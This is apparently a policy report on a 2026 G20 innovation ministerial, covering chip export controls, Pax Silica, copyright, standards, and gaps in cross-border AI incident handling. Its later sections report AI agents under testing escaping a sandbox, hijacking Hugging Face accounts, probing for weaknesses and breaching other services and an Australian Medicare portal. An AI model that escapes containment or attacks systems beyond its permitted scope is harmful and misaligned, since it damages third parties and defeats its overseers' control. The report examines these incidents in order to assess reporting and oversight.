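China's vice commerce minister told the same meeting that his country wanted to build open, inclusive and resilient supply chains with other G20 members, according to Yicai. TechRepublic called the agreement at Chapel Hill a "fragile strategic detente". That seems about right for supply chains, since both governments accepted general language and neither gave up a policy.

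The WTO has not resolved the dispute over chips either. China complained there about American export controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to decide matters of national security. WTO rules include an exception for a member's essential security interests, but governments disagree about how broadly it applies.

### Pax Silica, a supply-chain group without China

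The United States has taken the more sensitive part of the subject to Pax Silica, a group it leads. The group began in December 2025 with 11 countries and aims to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members called a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

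By the time Bean wrote *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that Canada and Mexico are absent. Bean nevertheless considers it the best placed of such groups.

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common framework for identifying the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, and commits the signatories to protect these together. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the ten are also in the G20. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive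 AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the aims include stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

G20 ministers would find it very hard to agree on such a text with Chinese officials present, and they could hardly discuss which technologies to protect from China. The smaller group can do both, but so far it has produced little more than a plan. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about who will pay for and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

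Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department filed the rule requiring licences for chips going to Singapore.

Chinese state media see the group as a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) says the group's members are building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. The newspaper has an interest in that view, but the group does exist to compete with China.

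### Why access to chips is also a safety question

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so whoever controls chip sales has some control over who can build such a model. Chips are also easier to count than software. A developer can copy a model in minutes, while a large data centre needs buildings, power lines and thousands of devices from a few factories. A government that wanted to know who might be training a dangerous model could start by locating the chips.

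The November rule pushes sellers partway towards this by making them consider who will use a data centre's computing power and how much they will use. A safety regulator would want the same information. But the American purpose is strategic, and a chip licence does not depend on anyone testing the models that run on the chip. Under these controls, an American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford without meeting any safety condition.

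It is also uncertain whether the controls make AI safer overall. They may slow some developers whom the United States distrusts, but they also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain that outsiders can't monitor, and to suspect that proposed safety rules are another way to hold it back.

The G20 would be a natural place to discuss these effects because it includes the main governments on both sides of the trade. But it decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block any text on the subject. China's absence from Pax Silica lets that group agree on more, but also prevents it from settling anything with China.

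### The balance between copyright holders and AI developers

To train a model, developers copy huge quantities of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. Many authors and publishers want developers to ask permission and pay. Developers often reply that copyright exceptions already allow the copying. National laws differ. American courts decide case by case whether a use is "fair", the European Union generally allows commercial data mining unless the rights holder opts out, and Japan has a broad exception for machine analysis.

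In pillar 4, ministers balanced the interests of rights holders and AI developers mostly by mentioning both. They described the "essential role" of copyright in protecting creative work, and also wanted to preserve "opportunities for AI development and deployment". In one sentence, they wrote that both "prior and express consent", which rights holders want, and "limitations and exceptions", which developers rely on, had helped to balance interests "in some members' jurisdictions".

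Ministers then left the decision to "each member's established legal processes". They also recognised the importance of "fair and appropriate remuneration", but only in accordance with applicable law, so authors gain nothing from this in countries where the law doesn't require payment.

On intellectual property, ministers mainly acknowledged issues, and the only action they encouraged was helping members, including developing countries, build and run their intellectual property systems. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, therefore overstated the result when he said the statement "ensures intellectual property frameworks foster and protect innovation", as quoted by the U.S. Department of Commerce. There is a reasonable case for the ministers' caution, because courts in several countries are still deciding how old laws apply to AI.

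Ministers were firmer about trade secrets, supporting "robust" protection and remedies for misappropriation. This matters to AI companies, which usually keep their training methods and often their model weights secret. A company could also cite trade secrets when outside safety testers ask for deeper access to a model. Ministers allowed for "an appropriate balance with other rights" but did not mention testing.

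WIPO, a UN agency, administers treaties such as the Berne Convention, under which countries protect the works of each other's authors. Its members can also negotiate new treaties, but this can be very slow. They took nearly two decades to agree a 2024 treaty on registering designs.

The WTO sets minimum standards for intellectual property, including limits on exceptions to copyright, and members can challenge each other's laws. In 2000 a WTO panel found that the United States had broken these rules by letting many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The United States paid compensation for a few years but never changed the law. A government that thought another country's exception for AI training was too broad could bring a similar case, but winning might not change anything.

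### Using AI to compare national rules

Pillar 5 is titled "AI for Standards and Standards for AI", and the first half is the more original. A company that sells electric heaters in two countries may have to test them twice because each country has its own insulation rules. An AI system could read both sets of rules, match equivalent requirements and list the real differences. Combined with scientific computing, it might also predict whether a heater that passed one country's test would pass the other's. Ministers thought such methods could reduce duplicate testing, product changes made to suit a single market, and the work of checking compliance.

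Using AI to compare long technical documents is sensible because the work takes specialists a lot of time. But if the system wrongly treated two tests as equivalent, a regulator might drop the one that would have caught a fire risk. Ministers wrote only about the "potential" of these methods and did not ask anyone to measure how often the comparisons are right.

Even when a comparison is correct, the importing country's regulator still has to accept a foreign test before the product can be sold there. The WTO can help because its members must generally base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, tell each other about significant new rules that depart from those standards, and consider accepting other countries' rules as equivalent. They can also challenge a rule that restricts trade more than necessary.

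### Testing methods and the consumer's choice

The second half of pillar 5 concerns standards for AI itself. In it, the ministers claim that consumers will choose the models that suit them best. Huang made a parallel point about producers, telling reporters that "every single company" had to take responsibility for developing the technology safely. The Star reports that he wanted product safety left to companies rather than officials.

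Consumers can choose only among the models that governments allow them to use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national" from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Lawfare later reported that access returned on 1 July. Until then, customers in Germany or India could not use either model, even if they preferred it.

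Buyers can't easily judge how well a model's safeguards hold up. Companies could publish their test results, but these would be comparable only if the companies tested in the same way.

The standards organisations ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, which in 2023 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps records, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. National standards bodies vote on the final text, so one objection does not necessarily block it. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI standards, which would presumably favour the ITU, a UN agency, over ISO and IEC.

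Finding out whether a particular model can break into a computer network requires a test standard, not just a certificate for good management. The standard would specify details such as which tools the model can use and how many attempts it gets. These details can determine whether a model passes, and sometimes whether a company has met its legal duties, so the technical committees that write standards can in effect make safety policy. In the European Union, for example, a company that follows an officially recognised standard for high-risk AI is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

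Ministers came close to this subject when they encouraged members to widen access to secure and trustworthy models "to enable innovation, advance measurement science for AI", and cooperate more. This could mean that members should advance measurement science as a separate task, or that they should promote access to models partly because it would improve measurement. A government could cite the first reading when seeking money for its testing institute, but the second would support that request much less. Ministers did not say which abilities to measure under either reading.

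## Who deals with model security when an AI system causes harm across borders?

When an AI system breaks into a computer in another country, at least two governments have to find out what happened and decide who should investigate. If the developer won't explain, they also need someone who can compel it to. Ministers at Chapel Hill reached no agreement on this. Their three texts (the statement, the Carolina Principles and the AI Prosperity Objectives) contain no provision on testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, protecting model weights or keeping AI systems under human control.

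### What comes closest in the Chapel Hill texts

Ministers wrote about related subjects, mostly in the G20 statement and the G20's Carolina Principles. The G20 objectives on skills mention only "secure AI adoption" and a wish for teachers to understand "responsible use".

| Missing provision | Closest passage | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Support for "measurement science for AI", and assessment of AI trials in public services | Ministers named no abilities to measure, and the trials are meant to show benefits |
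| Incident reporting | Supply-chain data for "real-time disruption monitoring" | This would reveal a shortage of parts, not an AI system breaking into a network |
| Protection of model weights | Remedies for misappropriation of trade secrets | A company could sue after a theft, but nobody has to secure the weights beforehand |
| Human control | Supervision and "appropriate risk management" in regulatory sandboxes | Ministers did not say what supervision involves or what to do if a system gets out |

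The omission of incident reporting is the hardest to explain, because ministers clearly valued early warning of supply-chain failures. A sentence on voluntary reporting of AI incidents would have fitted well beside the one on supply-chain data and required little of governments.

The other gaps are easier to justify. A government trying to protect model weights from Chinese or Russian spies is unlikely to plan that protection with Chinese and Russian ministers present. Tests of hacking ability also touch on the work of intelligence agencies, which trade ministers don't run. But governments can tell each other that an incident has happened without revealing how they defend their networks.

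### The Financial Stability Board's warning

Finance ministers met in Asheville the same week. A few days earlier, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had sent them a much blunter text. According to the FSB's (2026) summary of his letter, frontier models are showing more sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving, as well as "threat capabilities", and the most immediate concern is cyber risk.

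Several things could combine to turn a cyberattack into a financial crisis. AI can make it faster and cheaper to find software flaws, so attackers can try more targets at once. Many banks rent computing and software from the same few suppliers, so one flaw may expose dozens of banks. Customers who doubt their bank's record of their balance may then rush to withdraw money, even from banks that weren't attacked. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes Bailey as saying this "could undermine market confidence system-wide".

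Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty computers. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives and recovery could take years. Martin reports that companies such as Microsoft are issuing more security patches, but nobody has yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a wide scale.

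Bailey asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of models a priority "on a global basis", a request that went well beyond banking. He argued that "AI will not respect national borders", so differences between countries in law, cyber skills and the ability to recover could leave everyone vulnerable. For example, an attacker could break into a poorly defended payments company and use its connections to reach banks in a country with much better defences. Martin notes that many countries still have no safeguards on how developers build and release advanced models.

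The letter also covered a more familiar danger, a fall in the price of AI investments. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey was concerned about growing investment links between AI companies and large cloud providers, which could spread losses across markets. Finance ministries and central banks already have staff, data and rules for such problems, but few have anything similar for the release of a model.

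The warning probably came through the finance track because it has a permanent source of expert advice. The FSB has a secretariat in Basel, and its chair writes to ministers before they meet. Innovation ministers have no comparable body. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) calls the timing awkward because an existing institution issued the warning in the same week that the United States was asking the G20 not to create AI institutions.

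The episode partly supports the American position, though. A financial body noticed an AI risk in its own field without anyone having to set up a new agency. But the FSB is considering what steps it can take "within its mandate and expertise", and these do not include deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What finance ministers did with it

In the chair's statement published by the U.S. Treasury, finance ministers recognised "the importance of addressing risks" as investment in AI grows, including risks to finance and other sectors. They also wanted to use AI to strengthen cyber resilience. Central banks undertook to distinguish real gains in what economies can produce from changes in demand, since AI may cause both. In the statement, ministers did not repeat Bailey's call for safe release or mention frontier models.

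China's objections do not explain this, because they concerned trade, shipping and debt, and China accepted every passage on AI. Ministers may have thought that model releases were someone else's job, which is a reasonable view for any one group of ministers but a problem if every group holds it.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised AI security with reporters. He wanted more guardrails to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models, and expected President Trump to discuss AI with President Xi later that month (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*). Bessent presumably meant criminals and terrorists, who are a real worry, but the best-known incidents of the summer came from established companies testing their own models.

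Bailey wrote to the ministers again before their meeting on 15 October. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that the FSB had finished its guidance on adopting AI and would keep working on the subject in 2027. Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, reports that the guidance contains 12 practices for financial institutions to consider. These are useful but mainly cover how financial firms use AI themselves, so a bank could follow all 12 and still lose its records to an attacker using a model the bank had never bought.

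### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Ministers at both meetings had a real incident to consider. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had caused an "unprecedented cyber incident" at Hugging Face. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

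The facts came out slowly. Hugging Face's "attacker" only later turned out to be OpenAI's agents, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that by 29 July OpenAI was saying other services had been breached too. OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, a few days before the ministers met.

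More came out in mid-September, when researchers told Reuters that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main breach (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). Zhang (2026), in a Chinese-language commentary on Huxiu, cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. The staff may not have understood what they were seeing. But if this account is right, OpenAI had warning signs for weeks and no clear duty to tell anyone.

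OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, although Hugging Face has users all over the world. In a more clearly cross-border incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

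Australia belongs to the G20, the network of testing institutes and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but none of these memberships helped it learn of the breach sooner. OpenAI may not have known immediately either. Governments can't share a warning they haven't received, so any warning system between them depends on a company noticing the problem and reporting it.

### Who could make OpenAI answer questions?

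OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about Hugging Face, but a company that investigates itself also chooses what to publish. The European Commission's AI Office has some of the clearest powers to ask for more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to it without undue delay. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

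The Act may not cover every such case. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Suppose a company tests a new model, the model breaks into a hospital's network, and the company decides never to release it. On a narrow reading, the model never comes under the Act, so the company has no duty to report the break-in, even though the hospital was harmed.

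Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. It may matter that OpenAI was testing two models, only one of them unreleased. A reporting rule that depends on chance in this way is poorly designed, because developers understand the newest models least.

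Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Act is also vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), OpenAI did file a serious-incident report in another case. A company unsure of its duty can report too much or too little, and regulators will find it hard to compare the results.

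American law also has gaps. Prosecutors can demand documents when they suspect a computer crime, and Zhang points out that a person who did what the agents did would have committed several. But hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to show if no person chose the target. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but its law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A breach that harmed only computers might not qualify.

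Under European privacy law, a company that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities, whoever caused the breach. Hugging Face could therefore have faced a firmer reporting deadline than the company whose agents broke in.

### What each kind of body could have done

A G20 ministerial has no investigators and can't order anyone to hand over documents. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a guest at Chapel Hill, and ministers could have asked him to commit to telling affected governments about future incidents. They could also have agreed on what counts as a serious incident, named an official in each country to receive reports, and asked the OECD to collect the reports, since it already has categories for AI incidents.

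The main advantage of doing this in the G20 is that the contact list would include China, India, Brazil and Russia, none of which belongs to the testing network. Sharing reports this widely could help attackers if a report described an unfixed flaw, so the first message could include only the fact that an incident had happened, the systems affected and whom to call.

A testing institute could have repeated OpenAI's test in a sealed environment to see whether the agents would break out again, how often, and which safeguards would stop them. OpenAI would have had to give the institute access to the models, which is mostly voluntary for an unreleased model.

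Testers also need to examine their own laboratories. According to Martin, evaluations at Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have led models to target outside systems without permission. Testing a model's hacking ability requires giving it tools and some freedom to use them, which also makes an escape possible. The testing network is well suited to setting shared rules on isolating test environments, and its members could agree on them without waiting for ministers.

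A regulator with legal powers could do the most, if the company wants to do business in its market. OpenAI has customers across the European Union, so it has good reason to answer the AI Office. A smaller country could copy the European rules word for word and still get a slower reply, or lose the product.

**The Financial Stability Board** (FSB) has no authority over OpenAI or Hugging Face. It could have asked financial authorities to check which banks used software from Hugging Face and whether the intruders had tampered with any of it. AI regulators lack a common format for reporting incidents, but the FSB published one, called FIRE, in 2025. It lets a bank report a cyberattack to authorities in several countries in much the same terms.

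The FSB has a wider reach than the Asheville meeting. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including South Africa, which the United States had kept out of the G20, and it is in contact with about 70 others. The FSB could spread a lesson from Hugging Face widely through those contacts, but the lesson would reach central banks and financial supervisors first, and might not reach the hospitals or power companies that needed it just as much.

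No single body could have handled the whole case. A regulator would have had to get the facts from OpenAI, an institute would have had to interpret them, and the FSB or the G20 would then have had to warn everyone else. No agreement connects these steps, so each would have depended on officials who happened to know whom to call.

### The June order against two Anthropic models

A government can act much faster against a company on its own territory. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The cutoff lasted until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system, even though an executive order in June disclaimed one.

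None of the international bodies in this field could have done anything comparable. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, such an order might be the quickest way to limit the harm, but it is hard to imagine 20 governments agreeing on one in three days.

Export controls are a crude safety measure because they sort users by nationality. A restriction on foreign nationals blocks both a foreign criminal and a Japanese hospital looking for flaws in its own software, while an American criminal keeps access. It can also weaken defences. The FSB is studying how financial firms could safely use frontier models to protect themselves. A bank in Frankfurt that had built its checks around Fable 5 would have lost those checks for nearly three weeks.

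Foreign governments had no formal say in the decision, and citizens of American allies were not exempt. Foreign regulators could restrict a model further but could not restore it.

### An encryption weakness disclosed first to Washington

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

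Some people had known about the discovery for longer. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat either. The United States may also have briefed other allies that have said nothing publicly.

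The case for secrecy is strong. Publishing the methods would help every intelligence service and criminal group that could use them, and replacing encryption takes years. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. Britain has also confirmed the claim, so it no longer depends only on the two companies and the American government.

The fix is difficult because banks, ministries and phone networks around the world use much the same encryption, so nearly everyone has to replace it. The post-quantum standards are public, so any country can adopt them, but few can replace all their encryption at once. A central bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell whether to start with its payment system, its archives or its staff's identity cards.

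Other governments may also worry about how the first recipients will use the information. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and an unfixed weakness is useful for spying. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings this way. Still, officials in Beijing or Brasília would be naive to rule it out, and the possibility gives them a reason to distrust warnings that come through Washington.

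### Which countries the allied channels leave out

Four G20 countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement that also includes New Zealand. France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye are treaty allies of the United States and can hope to hear important news fairly early. Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have a weaker claim to early notice, or none. China and Russia can expect to be told last, if at all. Most of the African Union's 55 members and most smaller countries outside the G20 are in no better position.

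India and Brazil each run instant payment systems that handle billions of transactions a month. By Bailey's reasoning, a weakness in either system is also a problem for the allies, because banks and suppliers connect the systems. Excluding a government can leave the wider network weaker for years, even if it keeps a secret safer for a few weeks.

Even close allies can't fully rely on these channels. Australia learned late about its own Medicare portal, and the June order applied to allied citizens too. Allies' information depends on whether an American company notices and reports a problem, and then on what American officials choose to share.

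National computer emergency teams already warn each other about ordinary software flaws, often with a patch attached, and they could be a less political route for sharing reports of AI incidents. This would have helped with Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. It would help less with the encryption weakness, which has no quick patch and which the two companies and the US government have decided not to describe. For now, a government outside the allied channels can only start replacing its older encryption without knowing which parts are most urgent.

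## Why do governments keep growth and safety talks apart, and should they?

No treaty assigned growth to the G20 and testing to other bodies, and governments rarely defend keeping growth and safety talks apart. They argue about who should make rules for AI and how soon. The separation arises mostly because each government takes its questions to the meeting where it expects the best answers.

### What governments say they want

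The United States wants each country to write its own AI policy, preferably a light one, and opposes new international bodies. The Star reports that Kratsios called the American message at Chapel Hill "very simple: we want more growth and innovation around the world". He also likes to deal with partners directly. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he offered Asian and Pacific governments the "American AI stack", a package of American AI technology, and hoped AI would become a tool for "bilateral diplomacy". In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States added a "Tech Corps" of volunteer experts and financing for developing countries, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

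The Americans do check frontier models at home. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Sam Altman confirmed during the Chapel Hill meeting that the administration had reviewed it. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). The Commerce Department, which co-hosted the growth talks, also runs the American testing institute and the export controls, as Curi points out. The same department therefore handles both growth and safety, and the American objection is mainly to international bodies taking up safety.

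The European Union denies that it has to choose between rules and innovation. Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, argued in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) that the AI Act builds trust and gives companies one law for 450 million people, while the United States has a patchwork of laws. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios at Chapel Hill that the contrast with America was not "so like black and white", because American courts often deal with very similar concerns.

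Virkkunen also said the EU was drafting a plan for testing models before deployment and discussing it in the G7. After the G20 meeting she told Bloomberg that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue models, but that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". So the Europeans, who want more safety rules than the Americans, also take their testing plans to a smaller group.

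China wants the United Nations to lead. Its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the Chapel Hill meeting that AI is open by nature and that open-source models can narrow the digital divide, according to Yicai. Beijing is also building its own forums. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang complained that global AI governance was "still fragmented", according to Cairns's *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*. A year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The new organization adds another body to a system Li had already called fragmented.

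Before the meeting, Canada spoke of "public trust and safety". In a speech in Kyoto the previous autumn, its science ministry had warned against treating trust in AI "as an afterthought" (Government of Canada, *Science, Technology and Innovation for Future Society*, 2025). After Chapel Hill, AI minister Evan Solomon said his job was "to protect Canadians on our own terms", and that bills on privacy and online harms would go ahead. Hemmadi (2026), in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*, presents this as a rebuff to the Americans. Solomon's position is also an argument from sovereignty, which the Americans had themselves recommended over the previous two days.

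Developing countries mostly ask for access to AI and the skills to use it. In its chair's statement, South Africa's 2025 AI task force said that all countries needed a real part in shaping AI and had the right to regulate it. India's Vaishnaw likewise ties safety to fair access to computing. Virkkunen also said in New Delhi that AI governance should move beyond safety debates to access and practical results, especially for emerging economies, according to Telecomlive's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*.

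These countries don't form a bloc. India has a large software industry, belongs to Pax Silica and signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with the United States in February. A small country with few engineers and no data centres has less to offer potential partners and fewer of them to choose from.

### Huang's case and Hassabis's case

Company leaders disagree with each other at least as much as governments do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told ministers at Chapel Hill that AI is infrastructure, like roads or electricity, and that the worst outcome for a country is to be "left behind" (The Standard, *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*). He wanted governments to regulate only actual harm.

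Besides salesmanship, one reason for this is that early predictions about AI have often been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring to restrict models like GPT-2 would have covered systems that now look harmless, and it might have taken years to repeal.

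Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants frontier AI models tested before they cause harm, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. An industry-funded body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. It would answer to the US government and have a mostly independent board. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

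Hassabis wants to hurry mainly because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. He said in July 2026 that within 18 months such models could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes further on enforcement and wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

Huang's rule works best for harms that people can notice early and reverse. If a hiring system rejects good candidates, the company can withdraw the system and reconsider their applications. The rule works badly for biological weapons, because the first actual harm could be an epidemic. The rule also permits more regulation than Huang's tone suggests. Break-ins by AI agents were no longer hypothetical after the Hugging Face breach, so a government could follow his advice and still regulate how companies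 test their AI systems' hacking ability.

Both men have a commercial interest in their positions. Nvidia sells more chips if countries build quickly, and a month of testing would burden Google less than it would a small competitor. These interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they don't refute either one.

Hassabis himself pointed out a weakness in his plan when he told Axios (2025) at the Paris summit that rules to control AI only work when most nations agree to them. His American body would be a starting point for shared international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that China would pay attention. A Chinese developer might submit to the body's tests if it wants American customers, but it has much less reason to if it only publishes its weights.

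### Why rivals could all sign

Lutnick said that "innovation as a driver of growth brought us together", according to TechRepublic. The governments could agree mostly because they all want growth and none had to change a law. Kratsios said the Carolina Principles fit any legal system.

Analysts have also offered explanations based on self-interest, which are plausible but harder to check. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese open-weight models had made it more urgent for the administration to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". Light rules abroad would help American companies sell there, though they would help Chinese companies too. The Next Web argues that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none.

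China's signature is the most interesting one, given its objections at Asheville. China may have signed to keep relations smooth before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, though it would then be odd that it let the finance meeting fail. Kirton suggests that officials there may have been saving concessions for Xi to make in person.

The difference in wording explains more. At Asheville, the Americans wanted criticism of "non-market policies", a phrase widely understood to mean China. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) notes that the innovation ministers also wrote about unfair trade practices. But they added qualifiers that China could accept.

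China may also have been glad that safety was missing. The Star reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had just accused the United States of using "safety boundaries" to control the technology. If the Chinese government shared that view, it had little reason to ask for a safety section in a text that Americans were drafting.

The EU wanted to protect its AI Act, and the Carolina Principles did not challenge it. The Next Web had warned that a G20 consensus against oversight would make European enforcement look like an outlier. The final text contains no clause opposing oversight, so European officials could sign it without endorsing that position. The United States was also pressing them, including through tariffs, to relax their digital rules, so they may have wanted to avoid another dispute.

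The agreement is not good evidence that rivalry over AI has eased. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, in which the language of competition, race and rivalry never appeared in passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence of real cooperation. But the United States restricted chip sales to China from 2022 onwards while its diplomats were agreeing to some of those documents, so the wording may reflect G20 drafting habits more than cooperation. The Washington Examiner calls the Chapel Hill statement the beginnings of an American "answer" to the Shanghai organisation, although China signed it.

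### What separation has going for it

Governments often agree more easily when they discuss fewer topics. South Africa included inequality, bias and development in its 2025 AI texts and got two chair's statements rather than a consensus. The United States dropped most of those topics and got a consensus. The ministers at Chapel Hill probably wouldn't have agreed on anything if they had also had to settle who may test Chinese and American models.

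The weakness of this argument is that the Chapel Hill agenda was broad, running from copyright to factory permits. The finance hosts tried to concentrate on what Kirton calls uncontroversial issues, such as growth and government debt, and still failed. Vague wording seems to have mattered at least as much as a short agenda, and ministers could write vaguely about safety too. A wider agenda can even help, because it lets governments trade concessions. Brazil might accept an American testing standard in return for easier access to chips, but only if the same talks cover both.

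A better argument for keeping the talks apart is that testing AI models requires specialists. A trade minister can't judge whether an evaluator gave a model enough attempts at a hacking task, and shouldn't negotiate the answer with 20 colleagues. If diplomats could bargain over test results, people would have little reason to trust those results.

That is right about the tests, but ministers still decide who pays for them, whether companies must cooperate and what happens after a bad result. The FSB's letters to finance ministers show how to divide the work while keeping ministers informed. At the G7 lunch in June, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former FSB chair, compared a proposed forum on standards for frontier models to the FSB, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. However, OpenAI described the proposed forum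 as one for democratic countries, whereas the FSB includes China.

The network of testing institutes could send innovation ministers a similar letter. This would address the main American objection because it would need no new institution. However, China and India might ask why they should take advice from a network they don't belong to.

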